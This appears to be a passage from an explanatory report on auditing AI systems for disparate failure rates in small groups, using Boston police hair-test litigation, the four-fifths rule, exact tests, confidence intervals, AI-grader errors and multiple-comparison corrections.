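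Establishing disparate impact is only the first of three stages in such a case. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the plaintiffs can answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the First Circuit accepted that the hair test was job-related. It left for trial whether the city should have followed up positive hair tests with random urine tests before punishing anyone. The case went to a six-day trial in 2018, according to WilmerHale's *Righting a Wrong* (2024), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Boston dropped the hair test in 2021 and later paid $2.6 million to three officers and a cadet, according to the Associated Press's *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023).

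The table counts all positive results, correct or not, so the gap could reflect errors in the test, differences in drug use, or both. The cause doesn't affect the initial finding of adverse impact, but it matters when the employer defends the practice. An AI auditor can usually avoid this ambiguity by counting only responses that a grader has judged wrong.

The 2016 opinion also shows that a test can be accurate overall and still give doubtful results for a few people. The First Circuit called the test accurate in the overwhelming majority of cases because nearly everyone tested negative and nobody disputed those results. A state commission had considered the narrower question of whether a positive result alone justified firing an officer. It found that such a result did not show drug use to be more likely than not, and it reinstated five of the plaintiffs. The two findings are compatible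 because the court judged the test over the whole force, while the commission judged it for the people it harmed.

### The rule applied to rare AI failures

Some algebra shows how little the four-fifths rule can detect when failures are rare. The rule indicates adverse impact when the group's success rate is below 80% of the comparison group's, or

1 − *a* < 0.8 × (1 − *b*), which is the same as *a* > 0.2 + 0.8*b*.

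Even if the comparison group never fails, a gap counts as adverse impact under the rule only when the other group fails more than 20% of the time. The gap in Boston would have counted only if Black officers had 854 positive tests instead of 55. The chatbot in the example would have to fail the small group in just over 20% of conversations, about 200 times as often as everyone else. The gap in how often Whisper invents text would not count either, because the success rates Koenecke and colleagues measured for speakers with and without aphasia have a ratio of 0.995.

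An auditor could instead apply the rule to failure rates and flag any group whose rate is more than 1.25 times the comparison group's, but the First Circuit found that this reading flags differences too easily. For example, if a police department fired one of 500 Black officers and none of 1,200 white officers, the rule would indicate disparate impact because of a single dismissal.

The court gave other examples of the rule's odd results. A policy that led to firing 90 of 500 Black officers and no white officers would satisfy the rule, because 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs. A raise for 1% of white officers and 0.6% of Black officers would breach it, although it would affect far fewer people and much less severely. The rule also does not distinguish between firing one of nine Black employees and firing 100 of 900, though the larger numbers are much stronger evidence.

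A fixed threshold on the difference in failure rates also works poorly for rare failures. If an auditor ignored gaps of less than five percentage points, a group for which the system fails 1% of the time could never be flagged. Reporting the ratio of failure rates along with the number of extra failures is better for rare failures. A developer learns far more from "ten times the usual rate, or 90 extra failures per 10,000 conversations" than from a success ratio of 0.99. The auditor still needs a significance test or a confidence interval to judge whether the ratio could be due to chance.

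### Whether a gap must also be large

The city had a serious argument for requiring practical significance, since with enough data even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant. The First Circuit gave the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million tosses. The departure from 50% is statistically significant but amounts to one extra tail per thousand tosses. The court also mentioned a case in which another appeals court had found no disparate impact despite a statistically significant gap, because the gap was small.

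It acknowledged other arguments for the city. The Guidelines refer to practical significance. One purpose of disparate impact law is to uncover hidden intent, and a gap that nobody could notice without detailed statistics is unlikely to be intentional. Trying to fix a very small gap may also backfire, because it is hard to be confident that the replacement will do better.

The court nevertheless rejected the requirement, mainly because nobody could define it. Statisticians have no accepted test of practical significance comparable to the 5% convention for statistical significance, so judges would have to rely on intuition and employers could not predict the outcome. The size of gap that matters also depends on the stakes. The court noted that a small increase in a drug's mild side effects might be acceptable when the same increase in deaths would not. Labelling police officers as drug users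 and firing them is clearly one of the more serious harms.

The court also thought that other parts of the law already screen out trivial cases. A small gap rarely reaches statistical significance without a large sample, which plaintiffs often lack. Even with one, the employer can still defend a useful practice. The plaintiffs must then show that an alternative would have less impact, which is difficult when the gap is small. If the practice serves no real need, the court saw little reason to keep it just because it harms few people.

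Maatman and Riley (2014), lawyers who write for employers, said the ruling set the First Circuit apart from the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court. They called practical significance a key issue in workplace class actions, where samples can be large.

The case for requiring practical significance is stronger for AI systems than it was in Boston, because a widely used chatbot can supply far more data than a police force. With 100 million conversations from each of two groups, the difference between failure rates of 0.100% and 0.101% would be statistically significant, and an auditor who relied on statistical significance alone would flag almost every large group. Practical significance is also easier to define for AI systems, because a developer can set a limit for one failure in one product, while a court needs a rule for every employer. The developer should choose the limit before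 seeing the results, and it should be stricter for a harmful reply to a suicidal user than for a formatting mistake.

Small groups seldom need a separate test of practical significance, because only large gaps reach statistical significance in small samples. The greater danger is that someone will measure practical significance by the ratio of success rates, as the trial court did in Boston, and dismiss good evidence of a serious gap.

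### Groups that fall below two percent

Some rules exclude small groups before anyone calculates a rate. The Guidelines require employers to check for adverse impact each year, but the EEOC explains that this applies only to groups of a certain size. A group qualifies if it makes up at least 2% of the local labour force. For hiring, employers should also check groups that make up more than 2% of applicants, and for promotions, groups that make up at least 2% of the workforce. They must still keep records on smaller groups.

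New York City allows a similar exclusion for software. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Under rules adopted in 2023, the auditor's comparison may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include a justification for the exclusion, the group's size, and its selection or scoring rate.

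The exclusion makes sense for an ordinary employer. If 200 people apply for a job, 2% of them is four people, and a selection rate for four people means very little. But the strength of the evidence depends on how many observations a group has, and a small percentage of a huge total can still be a large number. The small group in the chatbot example falls below the cut-off because it makes up only 0.5% of conversations. In a sample of 10 million, that is 50,000 conversations, with about 500 failures instead of the 50 expected without a gap. Any reasonable test would detect that. The cut-off would also exclude people with aphasia, who make up well under 2% of the population, from the analysis of almost any general sample, however large. A minimum number of observations would be a better cut-off for AI audits, provided that the auditor lists the groups that fall below it as untested.

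Employers who follow the Guidelines can also miss adverse impact on groups defined by more than one characteristic. They must compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but the EEOC does not require them to compare Black women with white men, for example. The EEOC reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. This is an assumption about hiring, and it isn't mathematically guaranteed. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply, and the pass rate is 40% for Black women and 60% for each of the other groups. Black applicants as a whole then pass at 50% and white applicants at 60%, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio for women and men is the same, so both comparisons satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though Black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of each other group.

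The Guidelines are stricter about missing data. According to the EEOC, if an employer has not kept the required records and employs unusually few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

### US law and policy in late 2026

The Guidelines are close to losing their official backing. After the Justice Department's opinion against them in June 2026, the government's personnel office removed references to them from federal hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In October, the EEOC sent its plan to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reported. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have issued the rule.

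The law on disparate impact would remain in force if the Guidelines were rescinded, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and workers can sue under it themselves. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. For that reason, the First Circuit gave the Guidelines weight only to the extent that it found them persuasive, and its ruling in Jones does not depend on them. The Justice Department's constitutional objection could change more than rescission would, but only if the courts adopt it.

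Federal agencies have already cut back enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. The EEOC had once used arrest records as an example of how a practice can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still have an adverse impact.

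The government will also collect less data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC every year. The commission voted 2-1 on 8 December 2026 to end the requirement (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026; see also Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). When the commission proposed this in July, its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, and former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

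These reports give the race, ethnicity and sex of workers in each job category, but not how many people applied or were rejected, so they aren't enough to calculate a selection rate. That requires the records employers keep under the Guidelines. In June 2026 the White House's regulatory office renewed that record-keeping requirement until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The EEOC now plans a separate proposal to abolish it, according to *The Big Ten*, a summary of the agency's agenda by the law firm Constangy.

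## Testing one small group against the rest

An auditor can put the data in a two-by-two table, with a row for each group and a column for each outcome, and then test whether the small group's higher failure rate could be due to chance. Analysts of adverse impact mostly use the pooled Z-test, Fisher's exact test or Lancaster's mid-P correction. These tests agree when there are many failures, but when there are only a handful, they can disagree about whether a gap is significant, and all three miss most real gaps.

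The Boston police department's hair test shows how they can disagree. In 2005 only four officers tested positive.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black officers | 3 | 526 | 529 |
| White officers | 1 | 1,288 | 1,289 |
| Total | 4 | 1,814 | 1,818 |

### Three p-values from four positive results

The pooled Z-test compares the gap with the amount by which it would typically vary if both groups had the same failure rate. Let *a* be the group's failure rate in *n* observations, *b* the comparison group's rate in *m* observations, and *p* the rate for both groups together. Then

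Z = (*a* − *b*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)].

In 2005 the gap was 0.49 percentage points and the standard error (the bottom of the fraction) was 0.24 points, so Z was 2.02. On the normal curve, this corresponds to a p-value of 0.043, which is significant at the 5% level.

Fisher's exact test doesn't use the normal curve. It takes the total number of failures, *t*, as given and calculates how often chance would put at least the observed number in the group. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the group is

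P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × C(*m*, *t* − *k*) / C(*n* + *m*, *t*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With four positive results, the probability is 7.0% that exactly three belong to Black officers and 0.7% that all four do, or 7.7% in total. This is a one-sided p-value, since it covers only gaps in one direction. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, recommends doubling it for a two-sided test, which gives 0.154.

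The mid-P correction, which Lancaster proposed in 1961, counts only half the probability of the observed result:

mid-P = ½P(*x*) + P(*x* + 1) + P(*x* + 2) + …,

where *x* is the number of failures in the group. For 2005 this is half of 7.0% plus 0.7%, or 4.2%, and doubling it gives 0.084. The same four positive results therefore have a p-value of 0.043, 0.084 or 0.154, depending on the test.

Here are the two-sided p-values for all eight years, calculated from the court's counts.

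| Year | Z | Z-test p | Mid-P | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.92 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| 2000 | 1.82 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.176 |
| 2001 | 1.24 | 0.214 | 0.260 | 0.418 |
| 2002 | 4.99 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 2003 | 2.44 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| 2004 | 1.29 | 0.197 | 0.233 | 0.362 |
| 2005 | 2.02 | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.154 |
| 2006 | 2.49 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.048 |

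Five years are significant by the Z-test and four by each of the other tests. The First Circuit counted three significant years from the city's figures, which closely match the results of Fisher's test, converted to standard deviations, rather than those of the Z-test. For 2006, the city reported 1.95 standard deviations, just below the 1.96 needed for significance, but the counts give 1.98. The city's figure of 1.92 for 2004 may be a misprint for 0.92, since Fisher's test gives 0.91.

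The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests also affects which results are significant. An auditor who wanted to detect only higher rates among Black officers could use one-sided p-values, which are half those in the table. The result for 2000 would then also be significant under the Z-test, and the result for 2005 under mid-P. The auditor should choose both the test and the direction before seeing the data.

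### The dispute over Fisher's test

Fisher's test treats the size of each group and the total number of each outcome as fixed. Critics object that only the group sizes are usually fixed. If Boston had repeated its 2005 tests, the number of positive results might well have been two or seven instead of four.

In 1945 the statistician G. A. Barnard proposed a test that fixed only the group sizes. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of failing for each person in two groups of three. The chance that it fails for everyone in the first group and no one in the second is 1 in 64. Fisher's test gives 1 in 20, because it includes only the outcomes with exactly three failures. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of a difference under Barnard's test, although Barnard later agreed with Fisher.

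Yates defended Fisher's approach with a betting example. Someone deals five cards from each of two shuffled packs. The chance that the first five include at least three more red cards than the second five is 5.5%. If the dealer mixes the ten cards and shows them before anyone bets, the chance becomes 10.3% when five are red and 2.4% when four are red. The total doesn't show which hand has more red cards, but it changes how likely a large difference is, so a sensible bettor would take it into account. Yates argued that a significance test should also take the total into account.

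Statisticians still disagree about how much information a test loses by fixing the total number of successes, as Fisher's test does. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* concludes that it loses virtually none. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* puts the loss at up to 26% and favors tests that fix only the group sizes. Both describe Fisher's test as conservative, meaning that its false alarm rate is below the stated 5% and it misses more real gaps as a result.

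The test is conservative because a small table has few possible results. *Exact inference for categorical data* (Agresti, 2001) gives the example of two groups of four people with four successes between them. The one-sided p-value can be only 0.014, 0.243, 0.757, 0.986 or 1, so a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of 1.4%. In Boston in 2005, a two-sided test at the 5% level could have reached significance only if all four positive results had come from Black officers, which would happen by chance 0.7% of the time.

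Yates blamed the 5% cut-off for this problem. An analyst who only reports a p-value of 0.154 has not made an error, and readers can interpret it themselves. Mitratech, which sells compliance software to employers, replies that analysts cannot do this in US discrimination cases because courts expect a fixed cut-off. An automated audit that flags groups also needs a cut-off.

Agresti considers mid-P a sensible compromise. Mid-P can exceed the stated error rate, but it usually comes closer to that rate than Fisher's test does. He still prefers exact methods where someone must guarantee the error rate, as in drug approval or a lawsuit. The critics' objection to fixed totals is stronger for AI audits than for some employment decisions. An employer with ten posts to fill knows in advance how many applicants will succeed, while the number of times a chatbot will fail is not fixed in advance.

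### What simulations found in small samples

In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests by simulating selection decisions. Every test had low power, so they concluded that significance testing has limited value in small samples. The Z-test performed reasonably well except in extremely small samples. They advised against Fisher's test because its false-alarm rate was below the nominal level and it had substantially less power than the Z-test.

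In simulations, Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, found that the mid-P correction outperformed Fisher's test in a wide range of typical hiring conditions. It also controlled false alarms better than the Z-test in very small samples, though it had slightly less power under some conditions.

The choice of statistical test matters less here than the sample size. Suppose the earlier hiring test still passes 60% of other applicants and 40% of the group, but only ten people from the group apply instead of 50. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level, with the 60% taken as known, would flag the group only if two or fewer passed, and would detect the gap 17% of the time. The mid-P version would also flag the group if three passed. This raises the power to 38%, which is still less than half, and the false alarm rate from 1.2% to 5.5%.

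The four-fifths rule has the opposite weakness of raising false alarms in small samples. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) measured how often this happens by simulating groups with no underlying difference. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority, the rule indicated adverse impact 10% to 35% of the time when hiring was selective. Also requiring a significance test removed many of these false alarms. But in a small sample the test removes many correct alarms too, because it has little power.

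### Why rare failures mislead the Z-test

The simulations support using the Z-test or mid-P rather than Fisher's test, but they used conditions typical of hiring, where both outcomes are common. The Z-test can be very inaccurate when failures are rare. In the invented chatbot example, a reviewer found one failure in the small group's 50 conversations and 10 in the other 9,950. The Z-test gives 4.0 standard deviations, or a one-sided p-value below 1 in 30,000 on the normal curve. Fisher's test gives 0.054, or about 1 in 19, and mid-P gives 0.027.

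Fisher's figure is right, since it matches the 5.4% chance calculated earlier. The normal curve fails here because the group's expected number of failures is only 0.055, while the actual number must be a whole number. Zero failures is therefore unremarkable under the normal curve, but a single failure looks extremely unlikely.

Yates recalls Fisher's 1925 rule of thumb, which requires an expected count of at least five in every cell of the table. He considers it less reliable for two-by-two tables than for larger ones. The Boston data satisfy it only in 1999 and 2002. In 2005, equal rates would have produced about 1.2 positive results among Black officers. Yates also points out that disagreements between the tests depend on the smallest expected count, not the total number of observations. An audit of a million conversations can therefore have the same problem if the group is small enough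 or its failures are rare enough.

### How many conversations a test needs

Power is easiest to calculate when the comparison group is so large that its failure rate is practically known. If that rate is 0.1% and the test is one-sided at the 5% level, the auditor first finds the smallest number of failures that the small group would reach less than 5% of the time at a rate of 0.1%. The power is the probability that the group reaches that number at its true rate.

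In 500 conversations, a failure rate of 0.1% produces at least two failures 9.0% of the time and at least three 1.4% of the time, so the auditor has to require three. If the group's true rate is 1%, it will have at least three failures 87.7% of the time. The table gives results for other sample sizes, and for a group whose rate is only double the usual one.

| Conversations from the group | Failures needed to flag it | False alarm rate | Power if its true rate is 1% | Power if its true rate is 0.2% |
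|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5% | 26.4% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 2 | 3.7% | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| 500 | 3 | 1.4% | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 99.0% | 14.3% |

Power can fall as the sample grows. With 51 conversations, one failure is enough to flag the group, and the test detects a true rate of 1% about 40% of the time. With 52, the chance of seeing at least one failure at the usual rate rises just above 5%, so the auditor has to require two failures, and power drops below 10%. Auditors should calculate power at the exact sample size they expect, because a rough formula won't show these sudden drops.

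The mid-P correction avoids this drop but allows more false alarms. It still flags a single failure in samples of up to 100 conversations. At 100 conversations, its power against a true failure rate of 1% is 63%, compared with 26% for the exact test, but its false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 0.5%. That false alarm rate may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to read more conversations, but it would be harder to defend if the flag were the basis for a public accusation.

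A doubling of the failure rate is much harder to detect than a tenfold increase. The auditor would need about 9,000 conversations from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the comparison rate is known exactly and that the conversations are independent, which is unlikely if many come from the same few people.

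### What a non-significant result leaves open

A test with low power will usually give a non-significant result, whether or not there is a gap. A test with zero power can never give a significant one. If only two Boston officers had tested positive in 2005, Fisher's two-sided p-value would have been 0.17 even if both were Black. Gastwirth and Mehta (1992), in *The Usefulness of Exact Statistical Methods in Equal Employment Litigation*, questioned whether judges should prefer a non-significant result from a test with zero power to a significant one from a powerful test. They also criticised the argument that a result would have lost its significance if one or two more minority applicants had been hired, because courts accepted it without considering how much the change would reduce the test's power. The same objection applies to the EEOC's check on whether one different decision would reverse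 a result.

In *Bazile v. City of Houston*, the gap in promotion rates violated the four-fifths rule but was not significant by either Fisher's test (p = 0.15) or the Z-test (1.66 standard deviations). According to Dunleavy's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston*, the judge gave substantial weight to earlier promotion rounds, all of which had violated the rule since 1993. The non-significant results showed only that a single round contained too little information.

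To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version called two one-sided tests. The auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. One test is used to try to reject the possibility that the group's rate is higher by at least the margin, and the other to try to reject that it is lower by at least the margin. If both possibilities are rejected, the gap is probably too small to matter. The auditor starts by assuming a gap that matters, so a small sample makes it harder to declare the groups equivalent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that even this procedure can't show that a difference is exactly zero, only that it is too small to be important.

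A confidence interval gives the same answer. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that two one-sided tests at the 5% level both succeed when the whole 90% interval lies within the margins. In Boston in 2001, three of 530 Black officers and three of 1,404 white officers tested positive, and Fisher's p-value was 0.42. Newcombe's method, which combines a separate interval for each group, gives a 90% interval for the gap that runs from 0.1 percentage points in favour of Black officers to 1.2 points against them. This extends beyond a margin of half a point, so the year's results don't establish equivalence at that margin. The interval also includes the eight-year average gap of one percentage point, which was highly significant. A report of "no significant difference" for 2001 would have been correct, but it would not have shown officers that the data were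 also compatible with a gap that large.

An AI auditor usually worries only about a group doing worse, so one of the two tests is enough. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 500 conversations with a group. That result is consistent with the usual rate of 0.1%. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the group's failure rate is just under 1%, so the auditor can rule out a tenfold gap but not a fivefold one.

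*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) also recommends intervals and equivalence tests for showing that any effect is too small to matter. To support the claim that there is no effect at all, it suggests Bayes factors or likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. An auditor rarely needs that stronger claim, since nobody expects two groups' failure rates to match exactly.

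### Intervals for small AI evaluations

Many AI evaluations calculate intervals from the normal curve with the Wald formula, *a* ± 1.96√[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*]. This formula estimates the uncertainty from the observed failure rate, so if there are no failures, it gives an interval of zero width and implies complete certainty. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true rate that a Z-test would not reject. Its limits are

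[*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval does the same with exact probabilities. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of plausible rates before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. This table compares the four for a group of 50 conversations.

| 95% interval | No failures in 50 | One failure in 50 |
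|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.35% to 10.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 0.48% to 10.4% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also did poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. For comparisons between two systems, intervals derived from Fisher's test were also too wide, and Bayesian ones worked well. When questions came in related clusters, only intervals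 from a Bayesian model of those clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

Other work mostly supports using Wilson intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wald intervals consistently contained the true rate too rarely, while Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its observed rates were close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends them for AI agents tested in as few as three runs, even when success rates are very low or very high.

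That last recommendation goes too far. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so very few were as low as the failure rates that concern an auditor. Agresti warns that Wilson coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is close to zero, even in large samples. If a chatbot fails a group in 0.1% of conversations and the auditor has 170 conversations from that group, a single failure puts the lower Wilson limit at 0.104%, above the true rate. The interval therefore misses the true rate whenever a failure appears, which happens 16% of the time. With three runs and a true failure rate of 6%, it misses 17% of the time.

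For small groups with rare failures, Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice for flagging because its coverage never falls below 95%. The extra width is a small drawback. With one failure in 50 conversations, its upper limit is almost the same as Wilson's. The lower limits differ more, and the lower limit determines whether the group is flagged as failing more often than everyone else.

### Errors by an AI grader

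All these calculations assume that the failures were counted correctly. Developers often use another AI model as the grader, then check its agreement with human graders on a sample. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on the grader's raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a grader with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

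High overall agreement between a grader and humans can hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose a chatbot fails everyone 0.1% of the time, and a grader catches every real failure. The grader also wrongly marks 0.1% of sound conversations as failures, but this rises to 1% for a group that writes in an unfamiliar dialect and makes up 0.5% of conversations. The grader agrees with humans on 99.9% of all conversations. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is about 0.66, in the range usually called substantial. The group's apparent failure rate is 1.1%, against 0.2% for everyone else. In 500 conversations from the group, the auditor would typically see five or six apparent failures. If the group's apparent rate were also 0.2%, five or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the difference would look convincing even though the chatbot fails everyone at the same rate.

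Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to correct the AI grader's average. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = grader's rate on all conversations + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the checked conversations.

If the grader marks 2% of a group's conversations as failures, and in a random sample of 100 of them it marks two failures while humans find one, the corrected rate is 1%. The correction has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the result is still very uncertain. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades before it reports a corrected result, but if the failure rate is 1%, 15 conversations will usually contain no failures.

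The human grades also have to come from the group itself. A random sample of 100 conversations from all users would include, on average, only 0.5 conversations from a group with a 0.5% share, so the correction would reflect how the grader treats everyone else. When failures are rare, a human can quickly read every conversation the grader flagged in the group. In the dialect example, this would mean reading five or six conversations and would remove nearly all the apparent gap. It wouldn't find failures the grader missed, so someone would also have to read a random sample of the group's conversations that the grader passed.

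## Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests one group at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 100 groups and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, if the system fails equally often for every group. An audit can easily include more than 100 groups. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four levels of education make 240 combinations, or 629 groups if the auditor also tests broader ones such as women over 65. Statisticians can limit false alarms only by requiring stronger evidence for every group, and small groups rarely have enough data to provide it.

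Exact tests only slightly reduce the problem of false alarms across many groups. With a usual failure rate of 0.1%, the exact test for a group of 500 conversations has a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Across 100 such groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 76%.

### Two ways to correct

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rate is 23% for five independent tests, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50, according to 2008 guidelines from the Institute of Education Sciences, a US government research agency. The Bonferroni correction keeps the rate at or below 5% by dividing the p-value threshold of 5% by the number of tests. With ten groups, the auditor flags only those with a p-value of 0.005 or less. Each test then has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false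 alarm can't exceed the sum of these ten chances, which is at most 5%, even if the groups overlap.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with its own threshold:

*p*(*k*) ≤ (*k* / *m*) × 5%.

The auditor then finds the last p-value on the list that meets its threshold, and flags that group and every group above it.

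The table applies both procedures to an invented audit of ten groups, using exact one-sided p-values against a usual failure rate of 0.1%.

| Group | Conversations | Failures | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 4 | 0.0017 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 160 | 2 | 0.0115 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| C | 500 | 3 | 0.0143 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 0.0488 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
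| E | 500 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| F | 200 | 1 | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| G | 500 | 1 | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| H, I, J | 500 each | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.040 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag A, B, C and D. Bonferroni flags only A. Benjamini-Hochberg flags A, B and C, because C is the last group to meet its threshold. The list includes B, even though B misses its own threshold, because the method limits the expected share of false alarms in the whole list. If none of the ten groups had a gap, chance would produce on average at most 10 × 0.0143, or 0.14, p-values as small as C's. The audit found three, so false alarms should account for less than 5% of them. Adding D would raise that figure to 12%.

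The 5% is an average over many audits, so all three flags in a particular audit could be false. If no group has a real gap, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

### What the correction costs a small group

Using a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups raises the number of failures needed to flag a group of 500 conversations from three to five. If the group's true failure rate is 1%, ten times the baseline, the power falls from 87.7% to 56%. The auditor would need about 800 conversations from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 300 for a single test. For a group of 50, the number of failures needed rises from one to three, and the power falls from 40% to 1.4%.

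Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict than Bonferroni, but how much less depends on the other groups' results. In an audit of 100 groups with 500 conversations each, four failures in a group give a p-value of 0.0017. This is significant if at least four groups have four or more failures, because the fourth threshold is 0.002. If only one group has four failures, its p-value must meet the first threshold of 0.0005, the same as under Bonferroni, and is too high. The procedure therefore improves least on Bonferroni when only one small group has a high failure rate.

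Testing fewer groups also preserves power. The Institute of Education Sciences recommends that researchers rank their questions and publish the plan before collecting data, and warns against blindly correcting for every outcome and subgroup together. If an AI auditor names ten priority groups in advance, the Bonferroni correction requires four failures in 500 conversations instead of five, and the power is 74%. However, a group left off the list gets no test, or only an exploratory one.

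### The dispute over correcting

Lawyers disputed these choices in an age discrimination case. In March 2009, Pittsburgh Glass Works dismissed about 100 salaried employees, and several who were over 50 sued. Their expert, Michael Campion, compared dismissal rates above and below several ages. According to the legal blog Schachtman Law, he found no statistically significant gap for workers aged 40 and over (1.51 standard deviations), but significant gaps for the groups starting at 45, 50 and 55 (2.15 to 2.46).

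The company's expert, James Rosenberger, counted five age groups and lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 1%. None of the results was significant at that level, and the trial judge excluded Campion's analysis as "data-snooping". Campion replied that he had tested a single idea, that older workers fared worse, at a few regular steps in age, rather than searching through a huge number of possibilities. He said that nearly every step had given a significant result.

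The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the exclusion. In *Rudolph Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, Chief Judge Smith (2017) wrote that leaving out a correction may simply reduce the weight of the evidence. He added that the omission could justify exclusion in some cases, and pointed to a Texas court's decision. That court had cited an article that describes false findings as a common risk once an expert makes at least 20 to 40 comparisons.

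The choice of correction could have changed the result. The three significant gaps correspond to two-sided p-values between 0.014 and 0.032. Under Benjamini-Hochberg with four groups, the third threshold is 0.0375, so all three would pass. With five groups, that threshold drops to 0.03, so the weakest result would fail.

Schachtman Law criticises the ruling because the choice of correction is a matter of method, which judges are supposed to examine before they admit expert evidence. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary for these groups because they are nested. Anyone over 55 is also over 45, so the tests tend to give false alarms together. Schachtman Law is right that this makes Bonferroni a poor fit, but wrong that nesting violates its mathematical assumptions. Bonferroni doesn't assume independence, so it still controls false alarms. A model that treats age as continuous could have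 replaced the separate tests with one. An auditor of speech recognition could similarly relate errors to the length of a speaker's pauses instead of testing a dozen diagnoses.

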